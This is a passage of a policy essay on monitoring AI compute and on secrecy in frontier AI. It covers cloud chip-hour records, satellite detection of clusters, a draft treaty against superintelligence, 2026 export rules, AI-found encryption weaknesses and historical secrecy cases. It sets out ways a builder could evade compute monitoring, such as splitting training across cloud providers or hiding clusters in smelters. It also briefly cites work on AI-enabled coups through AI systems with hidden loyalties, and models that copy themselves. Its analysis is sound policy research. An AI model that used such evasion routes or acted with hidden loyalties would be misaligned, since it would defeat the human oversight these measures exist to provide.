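Cloud companies already record which chips each customer rents and for how long, because they need the records for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of monitoring or controlling chips and rates these records as usable now. It rates identity checks on customers as less ready, because companies would have to coordinate them.

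Under one proposal he describes, each cloud company would add up a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total neared a legal limit. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, which takes about 700,000 H100-hours, a company might ask questions at 350,000. But a customer who divided the work equally among three companies would use only about 233,000 hours at each, and none of them would notice unless they shared their totals. Training methods that need little communication between sites make this splitting easier. Cloud records also don't cover people who own their chips.

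Software can help tell AI training from other work. In one set of tests, programs that analysed signs such as power use and network traffic recognised training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Ansari warns that nobody has systematically tested these programs against customers who disguise their work.

### Satellites and power meters

A builder who avoids the cloud has to house the chips himself. Satellites can photograph a large data centre's substation and cooling equipment, and infrared cameras can detect its heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with as few as about 10,000 H100 chips, the size of the rogue state's hidden cluster in the earlier example. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A state that split its cluster evenly across ten sites could therefore be much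 harder to catch.

A state could also hide a cluster inside a factory that already uses a lot of power, such as an aluminium smelter. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every smelter to check that it is still producing aluminium. Power use alone doesn't show whether a cluster is training AI or doing other heavy computing, such as weather forecasting, and Ansari found no published study of how often monitoring based on power use would raise false alarms.

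Smaller projects barely show up in electricity use. Training BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That averages 150 kilowatts, about what 100 H100 chips draw.

### Looking inside the data centre

Inspectors inside a building can easily see whether it is full of AI chips, but finding out what the chips are computing is harder. An H100 chip already counts the operations it performs, but engineers designed the counters to find faults, and the chip's owner may be able to tamper with them.

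Some researchers want to build a tamper-resistant meter into each chip. One design has 10,000 tiny security circuits, each of which lets the chip work only until it has used up an authorised allowance. Together, the circuits would add at most 400 million transistors to a chip that has 80 billion, or 0.5%. No working prototype exists yet. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that another four years would pass before enough chips had them. Until then, reliable checks require people with physical access to the machines.

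Visits also have to be unpredictable. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises an American bill for allowing "periodic" audits, because a company that knows the date can move its chips beforehand. Nuclear inspectors make surprise visits for the same reason. Rehman says she has no legal training, but this criticism doesn't depend on legal expertise.

### Watching researchers

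Governments could also restrict research that makes dangerous models cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to this research, few enough for officials to interview them. They also propose encouraging whistleblowers.

Interviews could expose a state that hired well-known scientists, but they would probably miss a self-taught programmer who isn't on any list. They would also become much less useful if AI systems could do the research themselves. No major government now limits general AI research in this way, and democracies would find it hard to start, because such limits interfere with freedom of thought and association.

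### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, combine all these methods in a draft treaty. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids anyone to move towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Each country would have 120 days to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and put it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would own that many.

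The treaty would ban any new training run above 10^24 FLOP. That is a strict limit, since training Kimi K2.5 took nearly six times as much compute. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. Any run above 10^22 FLOP would need advance approval and could use only methods from an approved list.

For companies, the limits are fairly consistent with each other. Scher and colleagues calculate that, on optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At the 40% of peak speed used in the earlier examples, the chips would need five years.

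The treaty's thresholds fit less well for a lone actor with eight H100s. He would have to report a training run that passed 10^22 FLOP, which he could do in about five weeks, but nobody would be monitoring his chips. The two-week run on ten H100s that Byrnes imagines would use only about 5×10^21 FLOP, which is below the reporting threshold. Scher and colleagues accept that a new kind of AI that needed far less compute could defeat the treaty, which is one reason they want to restrict research as well as chips.

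The draft's chip limit could also apply to people it isn't aimed at. It counts memory as well as speed, partly to prevent training across many small sites. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and an RTX 4090 gaming card has 24, so on a literal reading, an internet café with 54 computers using that gaming card would exceed the limit. The definitions are provisional, and a final version could exempt the café, but a determined AI developer might then buy gaming cards to avoid the limit.

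### From data centres to homes

If better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a dangerous model, monitors will have to look for smaller and smaller clusters. Suppose such a model takes 10^26 FLOP today and the builder is willing to wait a year. At the usual 40% of peak speed, one H100 does about 1.26×10^22 FLOP in that time, so the builder needs about 8,000. The last two columns show how long the requirement takes to fall at two of the rates from the earlier discussion of cheaper training.

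| Compute needed | H100s for a one-year run | Power | Where they would fit | Wait if the need falls by 3 a year | Wait if it falls by 16 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 8,000 | 11 MW | A data centre | None | None |
| 10^25 FLOP | 800 | 1.1 MW | A small data centre | 2 years | 10 months |
| 10^24 FLOP | 80 | 110 kW | An office building | 4 years | 1.7 years |
| 10^23 FLOP | 8 | 11 kW | A house | 6 years | 2.5 years |

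If a project used 8,000 chips, intelligence agencies could look for its buildings and power lines. If it used 800, they would depend more on sales records and cloud companies. Eighty chips fill about ten servers and use less power than a large supermarket, so officials would need the right to inspect ordinary offices. To find eight chips, they would have to know who had bought or rented a single server, and then enter that person's home or monitor the machine remotely.

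The number of places to check grows just as quickly. The 15.7 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 could form at most 2,000 clusters of 8,000 chips, but nearly 2 million clusters of eight. But most of the chips are in large data centres, where a small dangerous project would look like one customer among thousands.

A builder can also use fewer chips by taking longer. Finishing in a month instead of a year takes twelve times as many, so doing even 10^23 FLOP in a month would require almost 100 H100s.

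Scher and colleagues recognise this problem and propose research limits mainly to stop the requirement from falling. They doubt that governments could monitor home computers and say that doing so would be morally undesirable. The treaty would therefore restrict science partly to avoid the mass surveillance that Bostrom's argument points to. If the research limits failed, governments would have to choose between accepting the danger and watching people at home.

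### How governments could lose the option

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett, who also helped draft the treaty, lists 15 ways governments might lose the ability to stop AI development if they later decided to. He considers some reversible, such as rival states refusing to allow inspections. He considers five almost impossible to reverse: training methods keep improving, a completely new method arrives, someone creates a catastrophically dangerous model, someone releases such a model, or someone releases a model that can run and copy itself without human help.

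Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor inference as well as training, even if the owner never releases the model. The owner could promise to delete it, but nobody knows how to prove to another country that every copy is gone, because ordinary training leaves many copies on many machines. A copy needs only a few chips to run, so governments would have to check clusters far too small for satellites to find.

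Barnett recommends cheaper steps that would keep the option open. Governments could require that new chips work only after their location is verified. They could limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent chips instead, which would keep most of the hardware in a few large buildings. A lone actor would then have to rent from a cloud company that knows his name. The restrictions would burden many buyers with harmless reasons for owning a server, such as a hospital that doesn't want patients' records to leave the building.

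He admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and concludes that governments should act early. This is a good argument for cheap precautions like counting chips, but a weaker one for expensive precautions, because the same uncertainty would justify acting immediately in any year.

### The law in late 2026

American law on AI chips is mainly about China. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a large amount of compute to companies based in certain countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), or about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

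In effect, the rule makes foreign data centres check their customers. American officials expect suppliers to keep records of these checks, including who ultimately owns each customer (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). A supplier can't avoid responsibility by not asking, because the law presumes that it knew of the forbidden use if the data centre withholds the information (Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026)).

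The list of countries includes Iran, North Korea and Russia, but the Commerce Department says the rule's main aim is to stop companies in China and other restricted countries from renting American chips abroad. The limit is also high for a small actor. A company that rented 750 H100s could repeat the training of Kimi K2.5 in just over seven months. The rule counts the chips in one data centre or several linked ones, so a customer might be able to rent more by using unlinked centres.

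Congress is considering further measures. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require location checks, audits or some other way of detecting whether smugglers have diverted exported chips. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.

Neither was law when Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) appeared on 3 December. Eastland then reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, that congressional leaders had agreed to put both into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The House has also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department require licences for using chips remotely as well as for exporting them (Kasanmascheff,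 *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026).

The United States briefly required broader reporting. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report very large training runs, and cloud companies to report very large clusters and check the identity of foreign customers. The cluster threshold was 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s, which was too high to detect a hobbyist. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to report serious safety incidents to the state.

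The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. This law is about safety rather than a rival power. It relies on developers' own compute figures, which Ansari notes the EU cannot independently check. Some researchers want to raise the threshold to 10^26 because many ordinary commercial models will soon exceed the current one. Anyone worried about small actors would want it lowered, for the reasons in the table above.

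China mainly regulates the AI-generated content that reaches the public. Since August 2023, companies have had to register generative AI services that could influence public opinion and submit them to a security assessment. The rules set no compute threshold and exempt research that doesn't lead to a public service, so they wouldn't cover a secret superintelligence project. The Chinese state does have many other ways of watching its citizens and companies.

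| Measure | Stated reason | Main target | Smallest project it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US remote-access rule (in force) | Stop companies from avoiding export controls by renting chips abroad | China | About 750 H100s |
| Chip Security Act (not yet law) | Detect smuggled chips | China | One advanced chip sent abroad |
| AI Overwatch Act (not yet law) | Keep the best chips from countries of concern | China | One Blackwell-class chip |
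| EU threshold (in force) | Reduce risks from the most capable models | Large developers | 10^25 FLOP, or about 800 H100s for a year |
| Chinese registration rules (in force) | Protect national security, the public interest and users' rights | Companies serving the Chinese public | Any covered public service |

None of these measures is designed to find a lone actor. The Chip Security Act covers the smallest amounts of hardware, but only outside the United States, so an American with eight chips in his garage would not have to declare them. Some measures could still obstruct a rogue state. North Korea would find it harder to rent or smuggle 10,000 H100s if every data centre had to know its customers and every new chip could reveal its location. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia also plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, which would help expose smuggling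 whoever the final buyer was.

### Can governments monitor chips without spying on people?

A record of who uses how much compute, and when, can reveal a company's plans or a journalist's investigation. Sastry and colleagues warn that monitoring chips could threaten privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power. A government could use its power to cut off a dangerous project's chips against a political opponent. Officials could also extend a system built to monitor data centres to small offices just by lowering the compute threshold.

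Some designs reduce how much the monitors learn. A cloud company can already count chip-hours without opening a customer's files. A location check needs to show only that a chip is in a permitted country, not which room it is in. A built-in meter could report that a training run had stayed below a legal limit without revealing anything about the model or its data, but such a meter is still years away.

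The MIRI treaty would intrude much further. Anyone planning a training run above 10^22 FLOP would have to give officials all the training code and supervised access to all the data, and get written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. At late-2026 rental prices, that much compute costs about $20,000 to $30,000, so the rule would apply to many university projects. The data might include medical records. The treaty's safeguards, such as a log of who has viewed the data, would limit misuse, but officials could still see the records.

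Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence is the greater threat to freedom, because without a treaty perhaps one to ten people would control it. This is a strong reply if superintelligence is close and the treaty would prevent it. It is weaker for someone who doubts either, because the treaty would certainly reduce their privacy and might not make them safer.

Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing entirely to protect ordinary users. This works as long as dangerous training needs hundreds of chips or more. If eight chips were enough, the exemption would also cover a lone builder.

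## What is being kept secret, and does secrecy slow the spread?

Chip monitoring would probably miss a builder who needs only eight chips. Secrecy could stop him even if nobody finds him, because he can't run a model he never obtains or repeat a method he never hears about. An AI company can withhold a model's weights, the methods that produced it, the results obtained with it, and the fact that the model can do something new. Some of these stay secret much longer than others.

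### What a company can withhold

A company can keep a model's weights secret for as long as its security holds, because nobody can guess hundreds of billions of numbers. But the secret loses most of its value within about a year, because open-weight models catch up.

Methods are harder to keep secret, since many employees know them and rivals can infer them from what a product does. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. It hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly so that competitors couldn't learn from it. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 in mathematics and programming, and published its method and weights. OpenAI's exclusive use of the method lasted about four months after o1-preview came out, or longer counting development time.

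A result is something a model has discovered, such as a flaw in a browser or a new way to attack a code. It may fit on one page, and anyone who reads that page no longer needs the model. Others can also discover the same result without stealing it. If n groups work independently and each has a 20% chance of finding a particular result in a given year, the chance that none has found it after a year is 0.8^n, which is 51% for three groups and 11% for ten.

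A capability's existence is easy to hide only while nobody uses it. A company that sells the capability, or warns people to defend themselves against it, reveals that it exists. That helps other groups searching for it, because they know there is something to find. As an invented example, if the news doubles each group's chance of finding it within a year from 20% to 40%, the chance that none of them does falls to 22% with three groups and to less than 1% with ten. Whatever the real percentages are, any secret will last less time if more laboratories are capable of finding it.

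### Eighteen days in June

Companies released their strongest models of 2026 in stages. Anthropic gave Mythos, its model for cybersecurity, only to selected partners through a programme called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak, according to the Greek news site Reporter. Approved customers could use these models over the internet, but the companies kept the weights.

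The US Commerce Department went much further on 12 June, when Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The requirement also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards.

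The letter cited the Export Control Reform Act, which lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited export regulations that let the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mondaq points out that the department had never before claimed that letting someone use a model counts as an export.

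Anthropic said the government was worried about a way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for hacking. It called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. It couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restrictions on Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

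The order prevented misuse of the two models for 18 days. It also cut off legitimate users, including organisations that defend critical infrastructure, which were the first to get Mythos 5 back. It did little to slow the spread of such capabilities, because it didn't stop anyone from training or releasing a rival model.

### Reviews that the government doesn't publish

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for companies and the government to cooperate on releasing frontier models. On 26 June, OpenAI said it was releasing its next models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and had told the government who they were.

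It is unclear how voluntary this system is. In July a White House official told CNBC that the government neither approves nor rejects releases and that the companies decide for themselves, according to Reporter. But in December VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down. He also wrote that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models".

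VandeHei names neither his sources nor the models, so outsiders can't check the claim. The practice may also have changed between July and December. One plausible reason for hiding such reviews is that announcing a model was too good at hacking to release would reveal to rivals what its developer had achieved. But with the reviews hidden, the public couldn't tell whether officials had blocked a model for good reasons or to favour a competitor.

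AI companies have also recruited former intelligence officials. In June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the NSA until that February, to its board. In August 2025 Anthropic announced an advisory council that included David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA. People with this background know how spies steal secrets. They may also make it easier for companies and agencies to settle things in private, though neither appointment is evidence that anyone has done so improperly.

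### The encryption warning

Most secure connections on the internet depend on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve. RSA encryption, for example, works because a computer can multiply two huge prime numbers almost instantly, but no known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from their product in a useful amount of time. A large quantum computer could solve this problem, so governments and companies have been moving to "post-quantum" encryption, which uses different mathematics.

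OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that AI models had found weaknesses in some existing encryption. Researchers at the two companies had discovered this separately "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the American government. The companies said they had consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

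The public had learned of the discoveries three days earlier. On 2 December the NSA called them a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that the agency told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to stronger encryption.

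A calmer statement came out the same day from the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. These agencies had concluded, together with the companies, that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". They didn't name the weakened systems, but they expected the AI capabilities to spread, including to criminals and hostile states, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. (The agencies call today's leading models "super intelligence", a much looser use of the word than the usual one.)

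Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also confirmed the discovery on the record. He told journalists that it was new and valid and affected algorithms currently in use, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). His agency had heard about it from the Americans through classified channels.

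The claims about a request to pause work come from unnamed sources. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration then asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. He says the private talks began in the summer and that the secret held for months.

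The New York Times also reported the request, citing people familiar with the matter. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA asked the two companies in "recent weeks" to limit any further research to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. That timing fits VandeHei's account if the talks began in the summer and the request came later.

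The companies' joint statement doesn't mention a pause, and VandeHei says it is unclear whether all of them agreed to one. The statement cites cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The news agency AFP took this as a sign that the companies are still running encryption tests, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

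### A different discovery that leaked

While the government was still keeping these weaknesses secret, rumours spread about another discovery. On 16 November Anthropic privately showed several outside cryptographers its work on lattices, the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. Ten days later the journal *Nature* asked whether AI had cracked internet encryption, as Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* recounts. People on social media falsely claimed that somebody had broken RSA.

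Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed on the work, then posted a hash of the title of Anthropic's main paper. A hash is a kind of fingerprint computed from a text. It can't be reversed, but anyone can hash a guess and see whether it matches. Adding random characters to the text before hashing it makes guessing impractical. Hoskinson hadn't added any, and the title was public by the next morning, according to the blogger thezvi's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

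Anthropic published the research on the evening of 30 November, and it turned out to be harmless for now. The attack it describes would need a quantum computer and beats older methods only for keys far larger than anyone uses. Against keys in actual use, it would take many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe, according to Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*.

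Elliot Glazer, a mathematician, complained that everyone who kept the lattice result secret for weeks had caused needless panic. That is a fair criticism of how Anthropic handled a result that endangered nobody. But thezvi points out that many critics also concluded that nothing serious was happening, and the NSA's warning two days later proved them wrong.

### Buying time to change the encryption

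Keeping an attack secret is useful if people replace the old encryption in the meantime. The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple rule for how much time they need. Let x be the number of years for which data must stay confidential, y the years it will take to change the encryption, and z the years until an attacker can break the old kind. Some data will become readable too soon if

x + y > z.

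A June 2026 executive order gives "high-value assets" and "high-impact systems" until the end of 2030 to change how they exchange keys and until the end of 2031 to change their digital signatures, according to *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto*. Counting from December 2026, y is therefore about four years for key exchange. If a hospital kept to the same timetable and had to keep its records private for ten years, the old encryption would have to hold until 2040.

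OpenAI and Anthropic plan to replace the encryption in their systems by mid-2027. To protect a business plan that is sensitive for one year, they need the old encryption to remain unbroken for only about a year and a half. Secrecy can plausibly give a well-organised company that much time, but it would have to last far longer to help the slowest organisations. It can't help with messages that an adversary has already recorded, because nobody can re-encrypt the adversary's copy. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now in the hope of reading it later.

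Fixing a secret weakness can also reveal it. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed publicly that he had been briefed on "a big deal" that he couldn't fully describe, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. On 3 December Google and Mozilla announced that they were moving away from P-256, a widely used encryption scheme. A codebreaker deciding where to look for the new weakness would notice this, though it doesn't prove that the weakness is in P-256, because quantum computers threaten that scheme anyway.

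Anyone choosing replacement encryption also needs to know which attacks have failed. More than 20 cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to assess Anthropic's papers, and they urged the laboratories to report what they had tried, which systems had resisted, and how much effort they had put in. Matthew Green, another cryptographer, argued in July, in remarks posted by Willison (2026), that there could be no better time for AI to get good at codebreaking, because the world is already changing its encryption and strong attacks would show which new systems deserve trust. Such attacks would help most if the results were public.

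*How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) likewise argues for responsible disclosure and outside review. In responsible disclosure, whoever finds a flaw usually reports it privately to the people who can fix it and publishes the details later. This works best when a single company can repair the flaw with an update, and is harder when thousands of organisations have built the encryption into their products.

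The NSA has a conflict of interest when it helps decide what to disclose, because a secret weakness in encryption helps it read other countries' messages. In this case it did warn the public, sooner than even the companies expected, according to VandeHei.

### The physicists who stopped publishing

In 1939, a few years after he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, Leo Szilard tried to persuade other physicists to keep their work on uranium secret. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published measurements suggesting that a chain reaction was possible. By mid-1940 the war had changed people's minds, and an American committee under the physicist Gregory Breit began holding back sensitive papers submitted to scientific journals.

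In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded to a discovery he had helped make about uranium. He found no responses, and saw that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and that April he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet project.

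The effect of Flyorov's letter is easy to exaggerate, because Soviet spies had already obtained details of Britain's bomb research by the autumn of 1941. Still, Flyorov learned something important without a leak, by noticing that physicists had stopped publishing on fission. A modern government could notice just as easily if several well-known AI researchers stopped publishing, or if a company suddenly stopped talking about a method.

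Secrecy worked better against Germany. In 1940 Enrico Fermi's measurements showed that very pure graphite would work in a reactor, but he withheld them at Szilard's urging. In 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite that was probably impure and got a discouraging result. The Germans turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, since the German project was also small and poorly funded, but publishing Fermi's measurements could have corrected the mistake.

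### The hydrogen bomb article

Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret as soon as it exists, even if a private citizen works it out at home. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

In 1979 the freelance journalist Howard Morland wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a small American magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He had pieced the design together from published material, interviews and visits to weapons factories. The government went to court, and in March a federal judge blocked publication. In September a newspaper in Wisconsin printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

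The court order had lasted about six months. By suing, the government also confirmed that Morland's description was roughly right. There is no good evidence that the article helped anyone build a hydrogen bomb, which requires an atomic bomb to set it off and materials that few countries can produce. Publishing an efficient way to train a superintelligence would give away much more if the chips were as easy to get as they are now.

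### Codes that people invented twice

Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British codebreaking agency GCHQ, devised what is essentially RSA encryption in 1973. The agency kept his work secret until 1997, and it is not known to have leaked. But the secrecy kept the method from the public for less than four years, because Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT invented it independently in 1977.

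That July, NSA employee Joseph Meyer warned an engineers' association by letter that its members might break arms export laws by presenting cryptography papers at a conference. The NSA said he had acted on his own. MIT waited until its lawyers were satisfied before mailing the RSA paper to thousands of people who had asked for it. At the conference, Stanford professor Martin Hellman presented two of his students' papers himself, because the university's lawyers thought they could defend a professor more easily than a student.

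In 1978 the US government put a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, but withdrew it after public protests. The NSA then settled for asking academics to voluntarily show it their papers before publication. The agency failed to keep public-key encryption to itself, and people now use it whenever they buy something online.

A codebreaking method called differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for much longer. Researchers at IBM found it in 1974 while designing an encryption standard for the American government, and kept quiet at the NSA's request. Outsiders rediscovered and published it about 16 years later. IBM had designed the standard to resist the attack, so its users were protected without knowing why. This was possible because one company controlled the design before anyone was using it, whereas nobody has that kind of control over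 the encryption now used on the internet.

### The argument for locking down laboratories

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* in 2024 that AI companies needed security closer to that of a nuclear weapons programme. He was mainly worried about China. He wrote that the methods companies were then developing could be worth as much as a computing cluster ten times larger, yet thousands of people had access to them and discussed them at parties in San Francisco. He thought laboratories should protect these methods immediately, before they had any weights worth stealing, because a method that leaked in 2024 could help a rival build the decisive model years later.

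For later stages he proposed data centres with no connection to the internet, offices built to keep out eavesdroppers, strict background checks, and constant monitoring of staff. Researchers would know only what they needed for their own work, and several people would have to approve important code before it ran. He expected companies to need the government's help, since few know how to resist a major intelligence agency.

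Aschenbrenner accepts that such measures would slow a company down, and that no company wants to be the only one to adopt them. But he thinks a country with a secure lead could give up some of it to make its AI safe, whereas a country whose secrets keep leaking would have to keep racing without a pause. This is a good reason to protect the weights of dangerous models. Whether it also justifies isolating the researchers depends on how much longer the lead would last and how much harm the isolation would do.

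### What secrecy costs

Secrecy increases a leading company's lead only if it slows the company's rivals more than the company itself. Suppose the company is six months ahead and a lockdown slows its research by 20%. Over two years it loses almost five months of progress. If its rivals had depended on leaks and now work at half speed, they lose twelve months, and the lead grows to about 13 months. If the rivals make most discoveries themselves and slow by only 10%, the lead shrinks to less than four months.

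Secrecy can also cause accidents. During the Second World War, the workers enriching uranium at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, didn't know what it was for. Emilio Segrè, a physicist visiting from the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, found that they were storing it in ways that could have started a chain reaction. Richard Feynman, who went there to help fix the problem, insisted on explaining the danger to the staff, who then redesigned their procedures. In an AI laboratory, an engineer who isn't allowed to know what a model can do might give it access to something dangerous.

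Secrecy keeps outsiders from checking how dangerous a result is. Anthropic's lattice results caused alarm while they were secret, but once Anthropic released them, outside cryptographers explained publicly why they posed no immediate danger. Outside experts can't do the same for the weaknesses that the companies are still withholding.

Employees who see something dangerous are also less likely to speak out if revealing anything can end their careers. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

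Aschenbrenner's own career illustrates the difficulty. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He says that the document wasn't sensitive, and that the company had earlier reprimanded him for sending its board a memo about poor security. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal. If a laboratory were run as he recommends, managers could punish someone like him much more easily, and outsiders would have a much harder time finding out.

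The most serious risk of secrecy is that it could leave an extremely powerful technology in the hands of a few people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, explains how this could end democracy. Anyone trying to seize power has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who might refuse, but someone with AI systems that could do those jobs would not need it.

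The report lists three conditions that would make such a coup easier: AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, AI systems that someone has built with hidden loyalties, and capabilities that only a small group has. Secrecy directly creates the third. It also makes hidden loyalties harder to find, because fewer people can examine the systems.

Davidson and his co-authors nevertheless want strong security, because an intruder who can change a model could make it loyal to himself. They recommend guarding the systems while giving several independent bodies access to them and information about what they can do. A government could follow this advice by strictly protecting model weights but telling the legislature when a company has reached a dangerous capability. An unpublished review by an intelligence agency doesn't satisfy the recommendation unless someone outside the executive can examine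 it.

### How much time has secrecy bought?

These secrets lasted for very different lengths of time:

| Secret | How long it lasted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Differential cryptanalysis, found in 1974 | 16 years | Academics rediscovered it |
| How to build an atomic bomb, from the first test in 1945 | 4 years, for the Soviet Union | Spying and Soviet research |
| Cocks's encryption method, found in 1973 | Less than 4 years | Academics reinvented it |
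| Morland's account of the hydrogen bomb, from the court order in 1979 | 6 months | Another amateur published much of it |
| OpenAI's reasoning method, from the release of o1-preview in 2024 | 4 months | DeepSeek published a similar method |
| Anthropic's lattice result, from its sharing with outside experts in 2026 | 2 weeks | Anthropic published it amid rumours |

The list is biased towards failures, because it can't include secrets that are still being kept. It is also too short and varied to give a useful average. But it suggests that secrets last longest when few people are looking for them. Very few academics studied codes in 1974, whereas thousands of researchers now work on AI. AI models can also search for results such as weaknesses in encryption.

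For superintelligence, the most important secret would be a cheaper way to train it. Take again the made-up company that builds a superintelligence with 10^28 FLOP. Suppose, very hopefully, that secrecy reduced the yearly fall in the compute needed from a factor of 16 to a factor of 6. Small actors would then have to wait longer before they could repeat the run within a year:

| | Wait at a factor of 16 a year | Wait at a factor of 6 a year | Time gained |
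|---|---|---|---|
| Lone actor with 8 H100s | 4.2 years | 6.4 years | 2.3 years |
| Small group with about 320 H100s | 2.8 years | 4.4 years | 1.5 years |
| Rogue state with 10,000 H100s | 1.6 years | 2.4 years | 10 months |

Keeping methods secret would delay the lone actor most, because he depends most on better methods to make up for his lack of chips. It would do least against the rogue state, which is also the most able to steal them. A two-year delay could be very valuable if the leaders used it to build defences.

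Little evidence suggests that secrecy could achieve such a large reduction. The factor of 16 comes from years when OpenAI was already keeping its best methods secret, but other companies made similar discoveries and published them. A lockdown also would not hide a brain-like method of the kind Byrnes expects if a university group found it and published it in the usual way.

Weights are a better target for secrecy than methods. A company can guard its weights without stopping its staff from talking to each other, and nobody can rediscover them by thinking. If the American companies kept their methods secret, DeepSeek and Moonshot could still keep publishing theirs.

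## Does fear of leaks keep states from working together?

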